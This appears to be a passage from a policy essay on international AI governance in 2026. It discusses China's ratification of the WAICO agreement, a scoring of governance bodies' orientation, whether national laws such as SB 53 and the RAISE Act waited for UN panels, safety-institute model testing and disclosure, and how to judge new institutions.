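On November 6, China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026)). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. He also spoke of advancing the preparations and bringing the organization into operation (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). WAICO had a treaty and a host city by then, but it was still being set up.

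The agreement provides for a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's priorities as training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds harmonizing technical standards. Standards could turn out to be the most important of these, because a country with no standards body of its own may adopt whatever WAICO offers. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will use Chinese-led standards.

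Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to measure how WAICO differs from other bodies. They scored founding documents on how much they emphasize sovereignty, development, openness, rights and safety, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. They then added the first three scores and subtracted the other two:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

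WAICO scored +2, the UN's two new bodies 0, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. The formula is biased toward positive scores, because a document with full marks on everything would score +1. The researchers also based the scores on their own reading, and they rated WAICO before anyone had signed the agreement. But these problems are too small to account for the gap between WAICO and the European texts.

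In June they also predicted that WAICO would attract mostly developing countries, set no political test for members and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI. These predictions look right so far. No G7 country has joined, and SESEC reports that membership is open to any state. Of the 37 members it lists, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had belonged to the Partnership.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO may help poorer countries get a say. It does little for the coordination argument, because it includes China but not the United States, and because helping more countries use AI is a different goal from slowing AI development.

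### Whether lawmakers waited

National and regional legislators mostly did not wait for the international bodies. China's rules on generative AI took effect before the IPAIS proposal, and EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act five months before Bengio's interim report. When California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, the UN Scientific Panel had been created but had no members. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act two months before the Panel had members. Illinois followed in July 2026, the same month as the Panel's first report, so the report came too late to shape the bill.

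When the EU did postpone some of its rules, it was waiting for its own standards bodies, not for a global panel.

A list of laws would not show a bill that a minister had shelved until the UN experts reported. Such delays are most likely in countries with small governments and no AI specialists, where waiting for the Panel might even be sensible. The record is much clearer for the places that regulate the largest developers. There, global talks have not held up national law, and lawmakers have been able to act without waiting for a global panel.

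### Where the reports have had an influence

The clearest link between an international report and a law is in California. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, cites the International AI Safety Report, and SB 53 drew on the California report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, had signed the IPAIS proposal. In Europe, Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

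These links show that legislators and regulators had access to the international assessment, directly or through its authors, but not that the rules would have been different without it. Many of SB 53's requirements also resemble the companies' Seoul promises, which came before the first full report. Still, Suleyman and Schmidt wanted experts to inform lawmakers, and something like that happened in California while the legislature was working. The state had commissioned its own experts to turn the global findings into advice it could use.

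The OECD, an older organization, provides a second example. According to Salvaggio's history of definitions, the EU took much of its legal definition of AI from the OECD. Legislators often borrow technical language that others have already negotiated, so a definition or testing method may influence law more than a chapter on risk does.

Judges could eventually use the Panel's reports to decide what a careful developer should have known, though the first report is five months old and court cases usually take years. If the Panel had described a danger in July 2026, a company sued over an accident in 2028 would find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. This effect could become significant, even though the Panel has no power over companies.

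### What companies have disclosed

Bengio's report and the UN Scientific Panel's, the two assessments most like the IPAIS proposal, mainly summarize existing research. Neither group can order a company to hand over a test result.

National bodies have obtained more access to AI models than international ones. In late 2024 the American and British safety institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published some of their findings. The companies took part voluntarily and dealt with each institute separately. The first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used a Meta model that anyone could download, so it needed no special access. The EU's AI Office can now compel companies to disclose information about their models.

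The OECD's reporting system for the G7 code of conduct comes closest to the voluntary reporting that the IPAIS signatories had in mind. Companies describe how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers, some of which may contain details that were not public before. But the OECD does not audit the answers, which is the usual weakness of voluntary reporting.

An international panel could get around this without any power of its own if governments shared what they learn with it. The AI Office, California and soon New York will receive incident reports. Confidentiality rules would limit what these regulators could pass on, though they could share totals or remove company names. For now the Panel would depend on regulators' goodwill, which is probably easier to obtain than a company's.

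### How to judge institutions this young

Joris de Mooij, writing for the Center on International Cooperation, credits the first Dialogue with setting up a process open to every country, trying out a format and finding some common ground. That is a reasonable amount to expect from a body's first year. The IPCC took about two years to publish its first assessment, and the IAEA needed more than a decade to settle its model inspection agreement, so the effect of either on national law after five months would not have been a useful way to judge it.

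The defence has limits, because a forum judged on process alone could continue indefinitely without achieving anything. Its members can always cite its attendance and its plans for the next meeting. De Mooij does not propose this standard, and expects the second Dialogue to do more than the first. AI also changes too fast for governments to be as patient as they were with the IAEA.

The process each body follows is easier to judge if people agree on the criteria in advance. The Panel could be judged on whether it publishes its members' conflicts of interest, answers outside reviewers and records disagreements among its experts. WAICO could be judged on whether it publishes its budget and shows that smaller members can outvote China. The Dialogue could aim to agree on a common definition of a serious AI incident by May 2027. Several governments already require companies to report such incidents,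 and they could adopt a shared definition without waiting for a treaty.
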